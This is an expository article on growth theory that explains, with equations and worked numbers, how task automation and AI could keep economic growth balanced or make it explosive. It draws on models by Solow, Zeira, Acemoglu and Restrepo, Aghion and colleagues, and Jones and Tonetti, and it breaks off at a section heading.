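# Automation and economic growth: will growth stay balanced or become explosive?

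## What do balanced and explosive growth mean?

Economic growth is the increase over time in the quantity and quality of what an economy produces. Automation, the transfer of work from people to machines, has accompanied growth since the Industrial Revolution, and economists have built models of how one affects the other. Artificial intelligence (AI) has given these models a new use because it may automate work that machines could not do before, including scientific research. In some models, growth stays at a steady rate even as machines take over nearly all work. In others, growth speeds up, and in a few, output reaches infinity at a calculable date.

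Steady growth is the case that rich countries know from experience. The usual example is the United States, which for most of the last century had among the highest incomes and most advanced technology in the world. Income per person there was about $3,000 in 1870 and more than $50,000 in 2014, in constant prices, according to the economist Charles Jones (2016), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. That is a nearly seventeenfold rise, or about 2% a year. The rate did wander: it averaged 1.76% between 1870 and 1929 and 2.23% between 1929 and 2007. In the Great Depression income per person fell by almost 20% in four years, yet by 1939 it was passing its old peak. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, carries the chart into the 2020s, past semiconductors, the internet and smartphones, and the 2% line still fits. (Before the nineteenth century growth was far slower.)

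In 1961 the economist Nicholas Kaldor summarized what economists then knew about growth in six "stylized facts", broad patterns that a theory ought to reproduce. *The New Kaldor Facts* (Jones and Romer, 2010) lists them. Output per worker and capital (machines, buildings and equipment) per worker both grow at a sustained rate. The return on capital, the ratio of capital to output, and the shares of national income going to capital and labour are all stable. The sixth fact, that fast-growing countries differ in how fast they grow, matters less here.

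US data mostly fit the pattern. The total capital stock is worth about three years of output. The capital share, the part of national income that goes to the owners of capital, averaged 34.2% between 1948 and 2000, but it had risen to 38.7% by 2012, and Jones could not tell whether the rise was temporary.

### The Solow model and the balanced growth path

One model accounts for the first five of Kaldor's facts together. Robert Solow published it in 1956, as did Trevor Swan independently, and most of the models of automation are extensions of it. It needs only two equations:

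Y = K^α (AL)^(1−α)

dK/dt = sY − δK

In the production equation, Y is output, K is capital, L is the number of workers, and A is the level of technology, which multiplies what each worker can do. The exponent α lies between zero and one. In a competitive economy, α equals the capital share, so a third is a reasonable value. The capital equation describes how the stock of machines changes as people save and invest a fraction s of output and a fraction δ of the stock wears out each year.

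Suppose first that technology and the number of workers stay fixed. Doubling the capital stock then raises output by only 26%, because 2^(1/3) is about 1.26. To double output, the economy needs eight times as much capital. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives the intuition for these diminishing returns: once every worker is fully occupied running the existing machines, another machine adds very little. But depreciation rises in proportion to capital, so eight times the capital means eight times the depreciation. Eventually all investment goes to replacing worn-out machines, and growth stops. Saving more raises the income a country reaches before growth stops, but doesn't keep growth going indefinitely.

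Lasting growth in this model therefore has to come from A. Suppose A grows at a constant rate g and the number of workers is fixed. Capital grows at the rate sY/K − δ, which is constant only if Y and K grow at the same rate. The production equation implies that output growth equals α times the growth of capital plus (1−α) times g, so output and capital must both grow at g. This is a balanced growth path, on which output and capital grow at the same constant rate and the income shares of capital and labour stay constant. The ratio of capital to output settles at s/(g + δ). With illustrative round numbers of 21% for saving, 2% for technology growth and 5% for depreciation, the ratio is three, as in the US data.

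If α is a third and the saving rate doubles on such a path, income per person ends up about 41% higher than it would have been. Growth runs above 2% during the transition, which may take decades, and then returns to 2%. In economists' terms, saving changes the level of income but not its long-run growth rate. The same distinction matters for every claim about automation, because a large gain in the level of income can look for a long time like a change in its long-run growth rate.

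Economists cannot observe A directly, so they infer its growth. They subtract α times the growth of capital and (1−α) times the growth of labour from the growth of output, and call the remainder growth in total factor productivity (TFP). On the balanced path just described, output and capital grow at 2% and labour does not grow, so TFP growth is about 1.3%. Capital appears to supply the other 0.7 points, though that capital would not have accumulated without advances in technology.

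Jones therefore rearranges the sum so that TFP's contribution includes the investment it brings about. Output per hour in US private business grew by 2.5% a year between 1948 and 2013. By this accounting, TFP contributed 2.0 percentage points of that growth, or 80%, while changes in the workforce, including better education, contributed 0.3 points and a rising ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1. TFP covers more than invention, because it includes everything the other terms leave out. Jones cites an estimate that 15–20% of the growth in output per worker between 1960 and 2008 came from opening skilled occupations to women and Black Americans.

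### Departures from balanced growth

The mildest departure from balanced growth is a single rise to a higher constant rate. Trammell and Korinek (2020) cite the Industrial Revolution as a precedent in their survey of the theory, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, because it raised world growth from near zero to somewhat over 2% a year. If AI permanently raised the American rate from 2% to 3%, incomes would double every 23 years instead of every 35. That would make an enormous difference to people's lives, but growth would be steady again.

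Growth could also keep accelerating. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, distinguish two forms of this. In a "Type I" growth explosion, the growth rate rises without limit, but both the rate and output are finite at every date. For example, if growth starts at 2% a year and rises by a tenth of a percentage point each year, it reaches 12% after a century. Output is then about 1,100 times its starting level, compared with roughly seven times under steady 2% growth.

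In a "Type II" explosion there is such a day. Output becomes infinite in finite time, which is what mathematicians mean by a singularity. It is not obvious that a reasonable-looking equation can do this, so it is worth working through the simplest one. Let A again be technology, and suppose that technology feeds its own improvement:

dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate is A^φ. If φ is zero, the growth rate is constant and A grows exponentially. If φ is negative, growth slows as A rises. If φ is positive, every advance makes the next proportional advance come faster. To solve for that case, divide both sides by A^(1+φ) and integrate from time zero, when technology stands at A₀, to time t:

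A₀^(−φ) − A(t)^(−φ) = φt

A(t) = 1 / (A₀^(−φ) − φt)^(1/φ)

The bracket shrinks steadily as time passes, and it reaches zero at

t* = 1/(φA₀^φ)

at which point A is infinite. With φ = ½ and A₀ = 1 the date is t* = 2. Technology has quadrupled by time 1, reached 16 by time 1.5 and reached 400 by time 1.9. Doubling times show why this happens. The first doubling takes 0.59 units of time, the next 0.41, the next 0.29, each about 71% as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings fit into two units of time, much as ½ + ¼ + ⅛ and so on adds up to one.

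The example has no natural unit of time, but a constant in front of A^(1+φ) supplies one, and the time left until the blow-up is then 1/(φ × the current growth rate). If growth starts at 2% a year and φ is ½, the singularity is 100 years away. The growth rate reaches 4% after 50 years, 10% after 80 and 30% only after 93, so someone living through the first half of that century could easily miss what was coming. If φ is 0.1 instead, the singularity is 500 years away. Any positive φ produces a singularity, but the size of φ determines whether it is close enough to matter.

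Trammell and Korinek point out that physics rules out both infinite output and everlasting exponential growth. A model with a singularity must therefore stop applying by the date of the singularity, and even the 2% path cannot continue forever. An economy could still follow one of these curves for a while, until land, energy or something else that was never scarce before limits growth.

Popular writing often fails to distinguish the two types. Aghion and colleagues read the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who wrote in 1993 of a coming singularity, as predicting a Type II event. In their reading, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who expected the singularity around 2045, seems to have meant a Type I event.

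### How fast is "explosive"?

Growth rates are hard to feel, and the difference between 2% and 30% is much larger than it sounds:

| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 10 years | Output after 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 2.6 times | 11 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 14 times | about 700 times |

Some writers use the last row as the definition. Davidson, writing for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), calls growth explosive when gross world product, the combined output of all countries, rises by more than 30% a year, about ten times the present rate. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use the same threshold but require output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, so that a rebound from a disaster does not count. Potlogea and Ho (2025), their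 colleagues at the research group Epoch AI, also use 30% in *AI and explosive growth redux*.

By explosive growth, economic theorists usually mean a rising growth rate, with no set threshold. The two explosions described by Aghion and colleagues fit this usage, as does "superexponential" growth in Trammell and Korinek's 2023 version of *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which means only that the growth rate increases. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, use "growth explosion" for a path on which income becomes infinite in finite time.

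In its wider sense, explosive growth is growth whose rate keeps rising, but an economy can be explosive by one definition and not by another. An economy that grew at a constant 40% would be explosive by Davidson's test, though its growth rate never changed. The imaginary economy above, which gains a tenth of a point each year, is a Type I explosion, but it would need 280 years to reach 30%. A short burst of automation might push growth above the threshold for a few years and then fade, and Erdil and Besiroglu count that among the routes to explosive growth. So an economist who doubts that growth will reach 30% this century may not disagree with a theorist whose model ends in a singularity. The threshold has one practical advantage, because statisticians could observe a year of 30% growth, whereas no finite run of data can establish that a rate will rise forever.

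### Output from tasks

Solow's production equation treats all work as a single quantity, L, so it cannot represent a machine taking over one particular job. Models of automation split production into tasks. A task is a piece of work, such as tilling soil or planting seed, that people do until someone automates it. The effect on growth depends heavily on how the tasks combine.

Trammell and Korinek use left and right shoes as an example of inputs that can't replace each other at all. A thousand left shoes and one right shoe make only one wearable pair, and making left shoes for free would not change that. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of one task falls by 1% relative to the others, buyers use σ% more of it relative to the others. For left and right shoes σ is zero, because nobody buys extra left shoes when they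 get cheaper.

The standard formula has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). With tasks numbered along a line from 0 to 1, and X_i standing for the amount of task i that gets done, output is

Y = [∫₀¹ X_i^((σ−1)/σ) di]^(σ/(σ−1))

The integral only adds up the contributions of all the tasks. A version with two equally important tasks is easier to try out:

Y = [½X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + ½X₂^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

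In this example, the economy starts with one unit of each task, which gives one unit of output, and each task receives half of the spending. Machines then raise the first task to 100 units while the second stays at one.

If σ is below one, the tasks are complements. At σ = ½, output rises to 1.98 and can never pass 2, however plentiful the first task becomes. Spending on that task drops to 1% of the total.

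If σ equals one, the formula becomes Cobb–Douglas, the multiplicative form used in Solow's equation. Output rises to 10 and has no ceiling, and spending still divides evenly.

If σ is above one, the tasks are substitutes. At σ = 2, output rises to about 30, and the plentiful task accounts for 91% of spending. Output would still be 25 if nobody did the second task.

As goods have become abundant, their share of spending has fallen in some cases and risen in others. Food does not substitute well for other things, and people spent a smaller share of their income on it as it became plentiful. Factory goods substitute for handmade ones, and Trammell and Korinek note that the share of spending on factory goods grew as they became abundant.

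When σ is below one, a task that improves slowly is a weak link that limits total output no matter how much the other tasks improve. Jones and Tonetti point out that even an infinite amount of some tasks, but not all, yields only finite output. Most models of automation assume that tasks are complements, based on indirect evidence.

The elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, differs from the elasticity between capital and labour, which is the only one many papers estimate. In Jones and Tonetti's model, a machine can fully replace a person within a task, but the tasks are complements. When wages rise, firms automate more tasks, so capital replaces labour across the economy more readily than σ alone would suggest.

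## How could two centuries of automation leave growth steady?

Machines have been taking over human work since the spinning jenny, yet American growth has stayed close to 2% a year for a century and a half. In the simplest model of automation, growth could not have been this steady, because each task that machines take over permanently raises the growth rate.

### Zeira's model

Zeira (1998), in *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth*, studied inventions that save labour but require more capital. The paper was mainly about why some countries are so much richer than others. Such an invention pays only where the wages it saves are high, so productive countries mechanize, poorer ones carry on by hand, and the gap between them widens. The same set-up also connects automation with growth over time. Aghion and colleagues write its simplest form as

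Y = A × X₁^α₁ × X₂^α₂ × … × X_n^α_n

where each X is the amount done of one task. The exponents add up to one and measure how important each task is. This is the Cobb–Douglas case, with σ equal to one. One unit of labour does one unit of any task that nobody has automated, and one unit of capital does one unit of any task that somebody has. Grouping the machine tasks and the human tasks gives, apart from a constant,

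Y = A K^α L^(1−α)

This looks like Solow's equation, but α now has a concrete meaning: it is the combined weight of the tasks that machines do. (Here A multiplies the whole of output and not just labour, so its growth rate g is TFP growth.)

If the workforce is constant, output grows at g plus α times the growth of capital. On a balanced path capital grows as fast as output, so

growth = g + α × growth

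growth = g/(1−α)

Dividing by 1−α makes growth faster than g because better technology raises output, some of the extra output becomes new machines, and those machines raise output again. The more tasks machines do, the more each round adds. With g at 1% a year, growth is 1.5% when α is a third, 2% when α is a half and 10% when α is nine-tenths.

But α is also the capital share. If machines went from doing a third of the work to doing half of it, the capital share should have risen from 33% to 50%, and growth should have risen by a third and stayed there. Neither rise fits Kaldor's facts. The US capital share stayed near a third while combine harvesters, welding robots and office computers spread. It later rose, but Aghion and colleagues note that growth was relatively slow in that period. Zeira's formula implies that growth should have sped up.

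The problem comes from assuming that σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, equals one. Each task then keeps a fixed share of spending, so once machines take over a task, their owners receive its share permanently. Growth can stay steady if people keep getting new tasks, or if the share of spending on automated tasks shrinks.

### New tasks for people

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) developed the idea of new tasks in *The Race between Man and Machine*. In their model, research can automate existing tasks or create new ones for people to do. Suppose production needs 90 tasks and machines do 30 of them. Machines then take over ten more, ten old automated tasks fall out of use, and ten new human tasks replace them. Machines still do 30 of the 90 tasks, so the capital share and the growth rate are unchanged, although many people have changed jobs.

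In the model, the price of labour, rather than coincidence, keeps the invention of new tasks in pace with automation. If automation gets ahead, displaced workers compete for the remaining human tasks, and wages fall relative to the cost of renting machines. Automating one more task then saves a firm less money, while new tasks that use labour become cheaper to run. Research shifts towards new tasks, and the share of tasks that are automated falls back. If new tasks get ahead, labour becomes scarce and expensive, and automation becomes more profitable again. These incentives return the economy to balance after a disturbance.

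This correction has a limit. Acemoglu and Restrepo find that firms eventually automate every task if the long-run cost of renting capital is low enough relative to the wage. The correction works by making labor cheaper, so it fails if machines still cost less than workers.

Even a successful correction may leave workers worse off. In an MIT research brief, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) describe an economy that settles on a new balanced path with a lower labour share and perhaps lower employment. They also expect firms to automate too much. A firm compares the cost of a machine with the wage it pays, but when it employs someone, society gives up only what that person could have produced elsewhere, which may be worth less than the wage.

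Jones and Tonetti raise a more technical objection, which is that when tasks are complements, a longer list of tasks means more weak links. If the tasks in the CES formula run from 0 to N instead of from 0 to 1, and a fixed workforce is spread evenly over them, output is proportional to N^(1/(σ−1)). Having 10% more tasks then raises output by 10% at σ = 2, but lowers it by 17% at σ = ½, in which case nobody would want the new tasks. The loss disappears if every new task replaces an old one, as in the 90-task example, but then something has to make the old task unnecessary.

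Jones and Tonetti therefore keep the list of tasks fixed and let people invent new ways of doing them. Farmers have always tilled the soil, first by hand, later with an ox and a plough, and now with a satellite-guided tractor. On this view, no new tasks replace the ones people lose to machines, so something else must explain steady growth.

### The Baumol effect

In 1967 the economist William Baumol observed that industries with fast productivity growth, such as farming and manufacturing, tend to shrink as a share of the economy, while those with slow productivity growth, including many services, expand. A haircut takes about as long as it did a century ago. But a barber could work in a factory instead, so barbers' pay has to keep up with factory pay, and haircuts become expensive relative to factory goods. People keep buying haircuts because a cheaper television is a poor substitute for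 one. Slowly improving activities therefore take a growing share of spending and hold down overall growth, which is known as the Baumol effect or cost disease.

An economy's growth rate is roughly the average of its industries' growth rates, weighted by spending. Suppose factories improve by 5% a year and services by 0.5%. When each accounts for half of spending, the average is 2.75%. If factories' share falls to a tenth, the average drops to 0.95%, even though neither industry has slowed down. Growth depends more and more on what Aghion and colleagues call "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

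Automation works against this by moving tasks from the slow group to the fast one. Aghion and colleagues combine the two forces by taking Zeira's tasks and setting σ below one. Let machines do a fraction β of the tasks. If firms spread capital and labour evenly, each automated task gets K/β units of capital and each human task gets L/(1−β) units of labour. With other technology held fixed and σ at ½, the CES formula becomes

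Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

Suppose there are nine units of capital and one of labour, and machines go from doing half of the tasks to doing 60%. Output rises from 3.6 to 5, and the capital share rises from 10% to 20%, much as it would in Zeira's model. Now let the capital stock double while machines still do 60% of the tasks. Output rises only to 5.6, and the capital share falls to 11%, because machine-made things have become plentiful and cheap and people spend a smaller share of their income on them. The capital share can therefore rise or fall, depending on whether automation or the accumulation of machines is faster.

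For any σ below one, the formula behaves like an ordinary production function in which BK is the effective amount of capital and CL the effective amount of labour, with

B = β^(−1/(1−σ))

C = (1−β)^(−1/(1−σ))

One might expect automation to act like better capital, since machines can do more things. But B falls as β rises. In the example it goes from 4 to 2.8, because the same machines now have more tasks to cover. C rises from 4 to 6.25, because the same workers concentrate on fewer tasks. When tasks are complements, automation therefore acts like an improvement in labour combined with a thinning out of capital. (If σ were above one, it would be the other way round.)

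Automation raises output here only if each automated task gets more capital than each human task gets labour. With one unit of capital and one of labour, the same increase in the share of tasks automated, from 50% to 60%, would lower output from 2 to 1.92, so firms would have no reason to automate the extra tasks.

### A constant rate of automation

In Solow's model, steady improvement in labour produces balanced growth. So if automation could make C grow at a constant rate, growth should be balanced here too. Let machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks each year:

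dβ/dt = x(1−β)

The human share 1−β then shrinks exponentially at rate x, approaching zero without reaching it. Since C is 1−β raised to the power −1/(1−σ), it grows at x/(1−σ). Meanwhile β approaches one, so B settles at one and stops changing. In the long run output and capital both grow at

growth = x/(1−σ)

With σ = ½ and x = 1%, growth is 2% a year. The capital share settles at (Y/K)^((1−σ)/σ), which is Y/K when σ = ½. If people save 20% of output and 5% of the capital stock wears out each year, the ratio of capital to output is 0.20/(0.02 + 0.05), or about 2.9, and the capital share is 0.35. These results are quite close to the US figures, even though the economy in the model is heading for complete automation.

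Labour keeps about 65% of income in the long run because the few tasks left to people are essential and expensive. The shares of individual industries still change. Farming and the parts of manufacturing automated by 1990, for example, keep losing their share of spending as their prices fall, but spending on newly automated tasks makes up for the decline.

The model is less successful before it reaches the limit. With these numbers, starting from no automation, machines do 63% of tasks after a century and 86% after two. Growth stays between about 1.8% and 2% throughout, but the capital share is only about 14% after the first century and 26% after the second, and it is still climbing. The shares become stable, as Kaldor described, only when machines do nearly all tasks.

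Faster automation raises growth, up to a point:

| Human tasks automated each year (x) | Time for the human share to halve | Long-run growth | Long-run capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 years | 2% | 35% |
| 2% | 35 years | 4% | 45% |
| 5% | 14 years | 10% | 75% |
| 7.5% | 9 years | 15% | 100% |

At the bottom of the table, workers concentrate on the shrinking set of human tasks so quickly that machines become the scarce input. Output becomes proportional to capital, and growth cannot exceed 15%, which is the 20% of output that people save minus the 5% of capital that wears out. Aghion and colleagues mention this case in a footnote and credit Restrepo with working it out. The steady path with a sizeable labour share therefore exists for a range of automation rates, but only if x stays constant. Nothing in the model explains why it would, because Aghion and colleagues assume the path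 of β.

They also acknowledge a larger weakness, which is that the result requires automation to be the only kind of technical progress. In reality, tractors replaced ploughs and then tractors themselves improved. By Uzawa's theorem, a standard result in growth theory, balanced growth with stable income shares requires progress that acts purely like better labour (unless capital and labour combine in Cobb–Douglas form). If machines improve as well, capital becomes effectively more abundant, and with x constant the capital share falls towards zero.

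A second simulation by Aghion and colleagues brings in other technology, growing at 2% a year, and chooses the path of automation so that the capital share stays constant for 150 years. One might guess that growth would then be constant too. Instead it rises at an increasing rate. On such a path

growth of output = growth of A + β × growth of capital

Capital growth of 3% a year adds 1.5 percentage points to output growth when machines do half of the tasks and 2.25 points when they do three-quarters. This is Zeira's multiplier with the automated share in place of the capital share. Aghion and colleagues call the condition for a constant capital share a knife-edge, because the growth of β has to slow at exactly the right rate.

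The last simulation by Aghion and colleagues alternates between thirty years of automation at a constant rate and thirty years with none, while other technology improves by 0.4% a year. Automation raises growth and the capital share, and both fall during the pauses. In year 100 the simulated economy has a high capital share and slow growth, rather like the United States in recent years. But they acknowledge that other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, and nothing in the model causes the pauses, so the match is suggestive at best.

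### Better machines and more automation

If better machines lower the capital share and automation raises it, the two effects might cancel out. Aghion and colleagues noted this possibility but didn't develop it. Benjamin Jones, one of the three, did so with Liu in 2024. According to Jones and Tonetti's summary, the Jones and Liu model can reach balanced growth while automation is still far from complete, which avoids the climb in the capital share described above.

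Suppose each unit of capital does Z units of a task, so that effective capital is ZBK. The cancellation then requires Z to grow as fast as B falls, which keeps the capital share constant on a balanced path. By the formula for B, Z must grow twice as fast as β when σ = ½. If machines do half of the tasks and take over 1% of the rest each year, β grows at 1% a year, so machines must improve by 2% a year. Once they do 80% of the tasks, they need to improve by only 0.5% a year. Growth is x/(1−σ), or 2%, in both cases. If machines kept improving at 2% a year, the capital share would fall towards zero.

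On their own, these are again knife-edge conditions. The cancellation is more believable because better machines cause automation. A firm automates a task when machines become cheaper than people. Better machines therefore lower the capital share by making existing machine work cheaper, but also raise it by leading firms to automate more tasks. Jones and Liu derive automation from firms' research, so the balance in their full model does not depend on an assumed path for β. Whether the cancellation is exact still depends on how research affects machines across different tasks. Aghion and colleagues thought economists did not know enough to settle this.

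Jones and Tonetti point out that when a firm switches a task from a person to a machine, the two cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, as the machine improves quickly. But improving machines on a fixed list of tasks soon runs into weak links. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950, 87% of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. (The figure is rough, since they used ChatGPT to estimate which tasks firms had automated in which years.) If that is even approximately right, growth kept going over the past two centuries because automation continued.

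### Automation driven by data

A more recent model shows that incentives need not lead to balance. Farboodi, Koh and Xia (2026), in *Data-Driven Automation*, start from the fact that AI systems learn from records of work. Law firms produce case files and self-driving cars produce driving data. In the model, each unit of a task that anyone completes, whether a person or a machine, adds one unit of data about that task. The data never wear out, and they make machines better at the task:

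machine productivity in task i = f_i × D_i^η

Here D_i is the stock of data on the task and f_i measures how useful the data are. The exponent η lies between zero and one, so each additional unit of data helps less than the one before.

If tasks are complements, machines end up doing practically all of them, and labour, as Farboodi and colleagues put it, "trains its own replacement". Even if automation paused, data would keep accumulating and machines would keep improving at every task, including those that people still did. Better machines would also lower the cost of renting capital relative to wages, through the Baumol effect. Machines would eventually become the cheaper way to do the next human task, and automation would resume.

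The process is very slow if the number of machines is fixed. The human share of tasks eventually shrinks in proportion to t^(−η/(1−η)), where t is time. Their simulations use an η of 0.2, which makes the exponent −¼. Halving the human share then takes fifteen times as long as the process has already run. In this case the automation rate x, which Aghion and colleagues hold constant, falls towards zero.

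Unlike in Jones and Liu's model, automation outweighs the Baumol effect in the long run, and the capital share goes to one. Wages rise at first, then level off because the gain from working alongside better machines exactly offsets the loss from being displaced by them. Automation can stall only if tasks are very good substitutes (σ above 1/η, or above 5 in the simulations) and data are much more useful in some tasks than in others. Machines then concentrate in the tasks they already do well, people keep the rest, and wages grow without limit. But if data from each task help with others, and a chain of such links connects the whole economy, machines take over every task in the long run, whatever the value of σ.

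Once people can invest in more machines, growth explodes in finite time, even if tasks are strongly complementary and returns to data diminish steeply, but wages still stagnate. To see why growth explodes, suppose machines already do nearly everything, people save a fixed fraction s of output, and nothing wears out. The capital stock K is then s times all past output, and the stock of data equals all past output, so the two grow in proportion. Machine productivity rises with K^η, total output with K^(1+η), and the growth rate with K^η. This is the singularity equation from the previous section, with η in place of φ.

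The explosion depends on machine productivity rising without limit as data accumulate. Farboodi and colleagues take the shape of that relationship from measurements of how language models' errors shrink with more training data. They then assume that a machine's economic productivity is the inverse of its error rate, perhaps raised to some power, which they call a substantial assumption. The mechanism also has little to do with most of the automation behind Kaldor's facts, since machines such as the power loom did not learn from data.

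## How much is gained when only some tasks are automated?

In the models so far, machines keep taking over new tasks. Suppose instead that they stop at a fixed list of tasks but become infinitely good at them. If tasks are complements, the tasks left to people are weak links that keep output finite. A desktop computer already has about 100 million times as many transistors as people could use in the 1970s, but, as Jones points out, its user is not 100 million times more productive, because people still have to do tasks such as deciding which matrix the computer should invert.

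### A ceiling on the gain

Jones and Tonetti work out how large the gain can be. They divide all tasks into two groups, those that machines will do with infinite productivity and the rest. With Y₁ and Y₂ for the amounts done in each group, and a₁ and a₂ for their importance, the CES formula is

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ)

In a competitive economy, each term on the right divided by the left-hand side equals that group's share of spending. We write s for the first group's share, though s was the saving rate in Solow's model. The second term is then 1−s times the left-hand side.

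When σ is below one, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative, so the first term shrinks to zero as Y₁ goes to infinity. If nothing else changes, only the second term remains:

Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1−s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Y_new / Y_old = (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

The gain is finite whenever s, the share of spending on automated tasks, is below one. Spending shares appear in the national accounts, whereas earlier results of this kind used the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is hard to observe.

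Software accounts for about 2% of American GDP. If it became free and unlimited, output would rise by about 2% at σ = ½ and by less than 1% at σ = 0.3. In a talk in May 2026, Jones gave the rule of thumb that an infinite amount of a task raises GDP by the task's share of GDP. This rule works only when the share is small and σ is about ½. More generally, if a task has a small share s of GDP, the proportional gain is roughly s × σ/(1−σ).

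Cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer, is a much bigger target. Labour receives about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of that pays for cognitive tasks, so s is a third. The table shows the factor by which output rises in this case and in some more extreme ones:

| Share of spending on the automated tasks | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
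|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| 33% (cognitive work) | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| 85% | 2.3 | 6.7 | 296 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |
| 99% | 7.2 | 100 | 1,000,000 |

Jones and Tonetti round the 1.19 down to a gain of 18%. The economics blog Conversable Economist reports a similar calculation from the journal version of Jones's essay. There, cognitive labour makes up half of all inputs and the gain is again 19%, which the formula gives at σ = 0.2.

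In the first column, the gains come late. Raising machines' share of spending from zero to 85% only slightly more than doubles output, while raising it from 95% to 99% doubles output again. This is why Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once machines take over the vast majority of the weak links.

Assuming infinite productivity makes little difference to the results. In the cognitive case with σ = 0.3, doubling the amount of cognitive work raises output by 14%, a tenfold increase raises it by 18.9%, and an infinite increase raises it by 19.0%. So in this model, the number of tasks AI can do matters much more than how far it surpasses people at a given task.

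The gain also depends strongly on σ. As σ approaches one, the exponent σ/(1−σ) grows without limit. At σ = 1, the Cobb–Douglas case, the gain is infinite for any share above zero, so even free software would make output infinite. The change is abrupt for small shares, since at σ = 0.99 free software would only multiply output by seven. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 as their main value, and a later section covers the evidence for such a low figure.

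### Putting the freed workers back to work

Jones and Tonetti derive the formula "assuming no other changes", which is a strong assumption when machines now do half of the work people used to do. The calculation holds the amount of every other task fixed, so in effect the displaced workers do no other work.

To see what they could add, imagine an economy in which people do all the tasks, equally well, and divide their time evenly. Machines take over a fraction s of the tasks. If the displaced workers spread out over the remaining tasks, each of those gets 1/(1−s) times as much labour as before. Output rises by that factor on top of the original gain, which makes the total

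(1/(1−s))^(1/(1−σ))

The same exponent governed the effective amount of labour, C, in the previous section. With s at a third and σ at 0.3, moving the workers increases the gain from 19% to 78%. When σ is zero, making one input infinitely abundant achieves nothing by itself, but moving the workers still raises output by half, because people who no longer need to make left shoes can make right ones.

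In the actual economy, capital already does much of the work, and displaced analysts can't substitute for machines. If cognitive labour, other labour and capital each receive a third of income, and all the cognitive workers move into the other human tasks, labour in those tasks doubles. Output then rises by 48% at σ = 0.3, limited by the fixed stock of capital. The extra output later pays for more machines. If the ratio of capital to output returns to its old level, as it does in Solow's model, output reaches about 2.7 times its original level, or four times at σ = ½.

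The 19% figure therefore applies before anyone has found a new job or built a new machine. A 2.7-fold gain is still a one-off rise in the level of output, but if spread over 30 years it would add more than three percentage points to annual growth.

The larger figures also have a weakness, because they assume that a former analyst is as good an electrician as anyone already in the trade. Growth also depends on how quickly people change jobs. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from Epoch AI, a planner can instantly move the whole workforce to the remaining tasks. If people move slowly, those tasks stay short of labour for longer and hold back growth more.

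### Three long-run cases

The list of automated tasks is unlikely to stay fixed, so Jones and Tonetti also consider how far automation might go. They distinguish three cases based on how good machines eventually become at the hardest tasks.

Machines may never manage some tasks, say 5% of them. Jones and Tonetti's candidates for at least the next several decades are sitting with a dementia patient through a confused night, rewiring a renovated building, running a kindergarten class, negotiating a delicate deal and playing professional sport. Automating the other 95% raises output by a factor of 20^(σ/(1−σ)), or 3.6 at σ = 0.3. If the economy starts with no machines and everyone moves to the last 5%, the factor is 72. An economy growing at 2% a year would take 216 years to grow that much, so the gain could look like lasting growth for a very long time. It eventually ends because the Baumol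 effect moves nearly all spending to the human tasks, and growth falls to the rate at which people get better at them. Jones and Tonetti put that rate at 0.5% a year, though this is a guess.

The guess may be too low. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, points out that a machine in this model either replaces the person doing a task or gives no help with it. In practice people often do a task together with AI, so better machines could make them faster at the tasks that hold output back. Companies would also have strong reasons to aim research at those tasks, whereas in the model a single stock of ideas improves everything. Coey does not build a model with these features, and concedes that suggesting them is far easier than modeling them. But together they make it less likely that growth would fall all the way to the rate of unaided human improvement.

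In the second case, machines take over every task by some finite date. This happens once wages have risen so far that a machine is cheaper than a worker even at the task machines do worst. Output then equals the capital stock, K, times its productivity, B, and capital grows at the saving rate times B, minus depreciation. Because B keeps rising, the growth rate does too, which makes growth explosive.

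Bayesian Investor's *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) makes a similar prediction, that by about 2030 AI will be more productive than people at whichever of the listed tasks growth requires. σ would still matter once the weak links are no longer human labour, contrary to that view, because the finite-gain formula holds for any scarce and essential input, and the same post expects limits such as energy after 2030. A better reason to distinguish such limits from labour is that people can invest in more power stations, but investment cannot quickly produce more workers.

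The third case lies in between. The human share of tasks shrinks towards zero but never reaches it, because there is always some task that machines can't do. Growth may then be steady or explosive, and the previous section contained an example of each: the constant automation rate of Aghion and colleagues led to steady growth, and the data-driven automation of Farboodi and colleagues led to an explosion. If income shares are stable, then

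growth of output per person = rate at which people improve + x/(1−σ)

so everything depends on whether the automation rate x settles down or keeps rising.

In Jones and Tonetti's version, x depends on research. More output pays for more research, research improves machines, and better machines lead firms to automate more tasks. Let F be the percentage by which output per person eventually rises, through this loop, for each 1% rise in total output. Total output grows at the rate of output per person plus the rate of population growth, so on a balanced path

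growth per person = F × (growth per person + population growth)

growth per person = population growth × F/(1−F)

With the population growing at 1% a year, growth per person is 1% if F is a half, 2% if F is two-thirds and 9% if F is 0.9. Once F reaches one, no steady rate satisfies the equation, and growth explodes. A lower σ makes F smaller, so weak links can determine whether growth is steady or explosive in this case, even though the human share of tasks vanishes either way.

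### Kremer's O-ring theory

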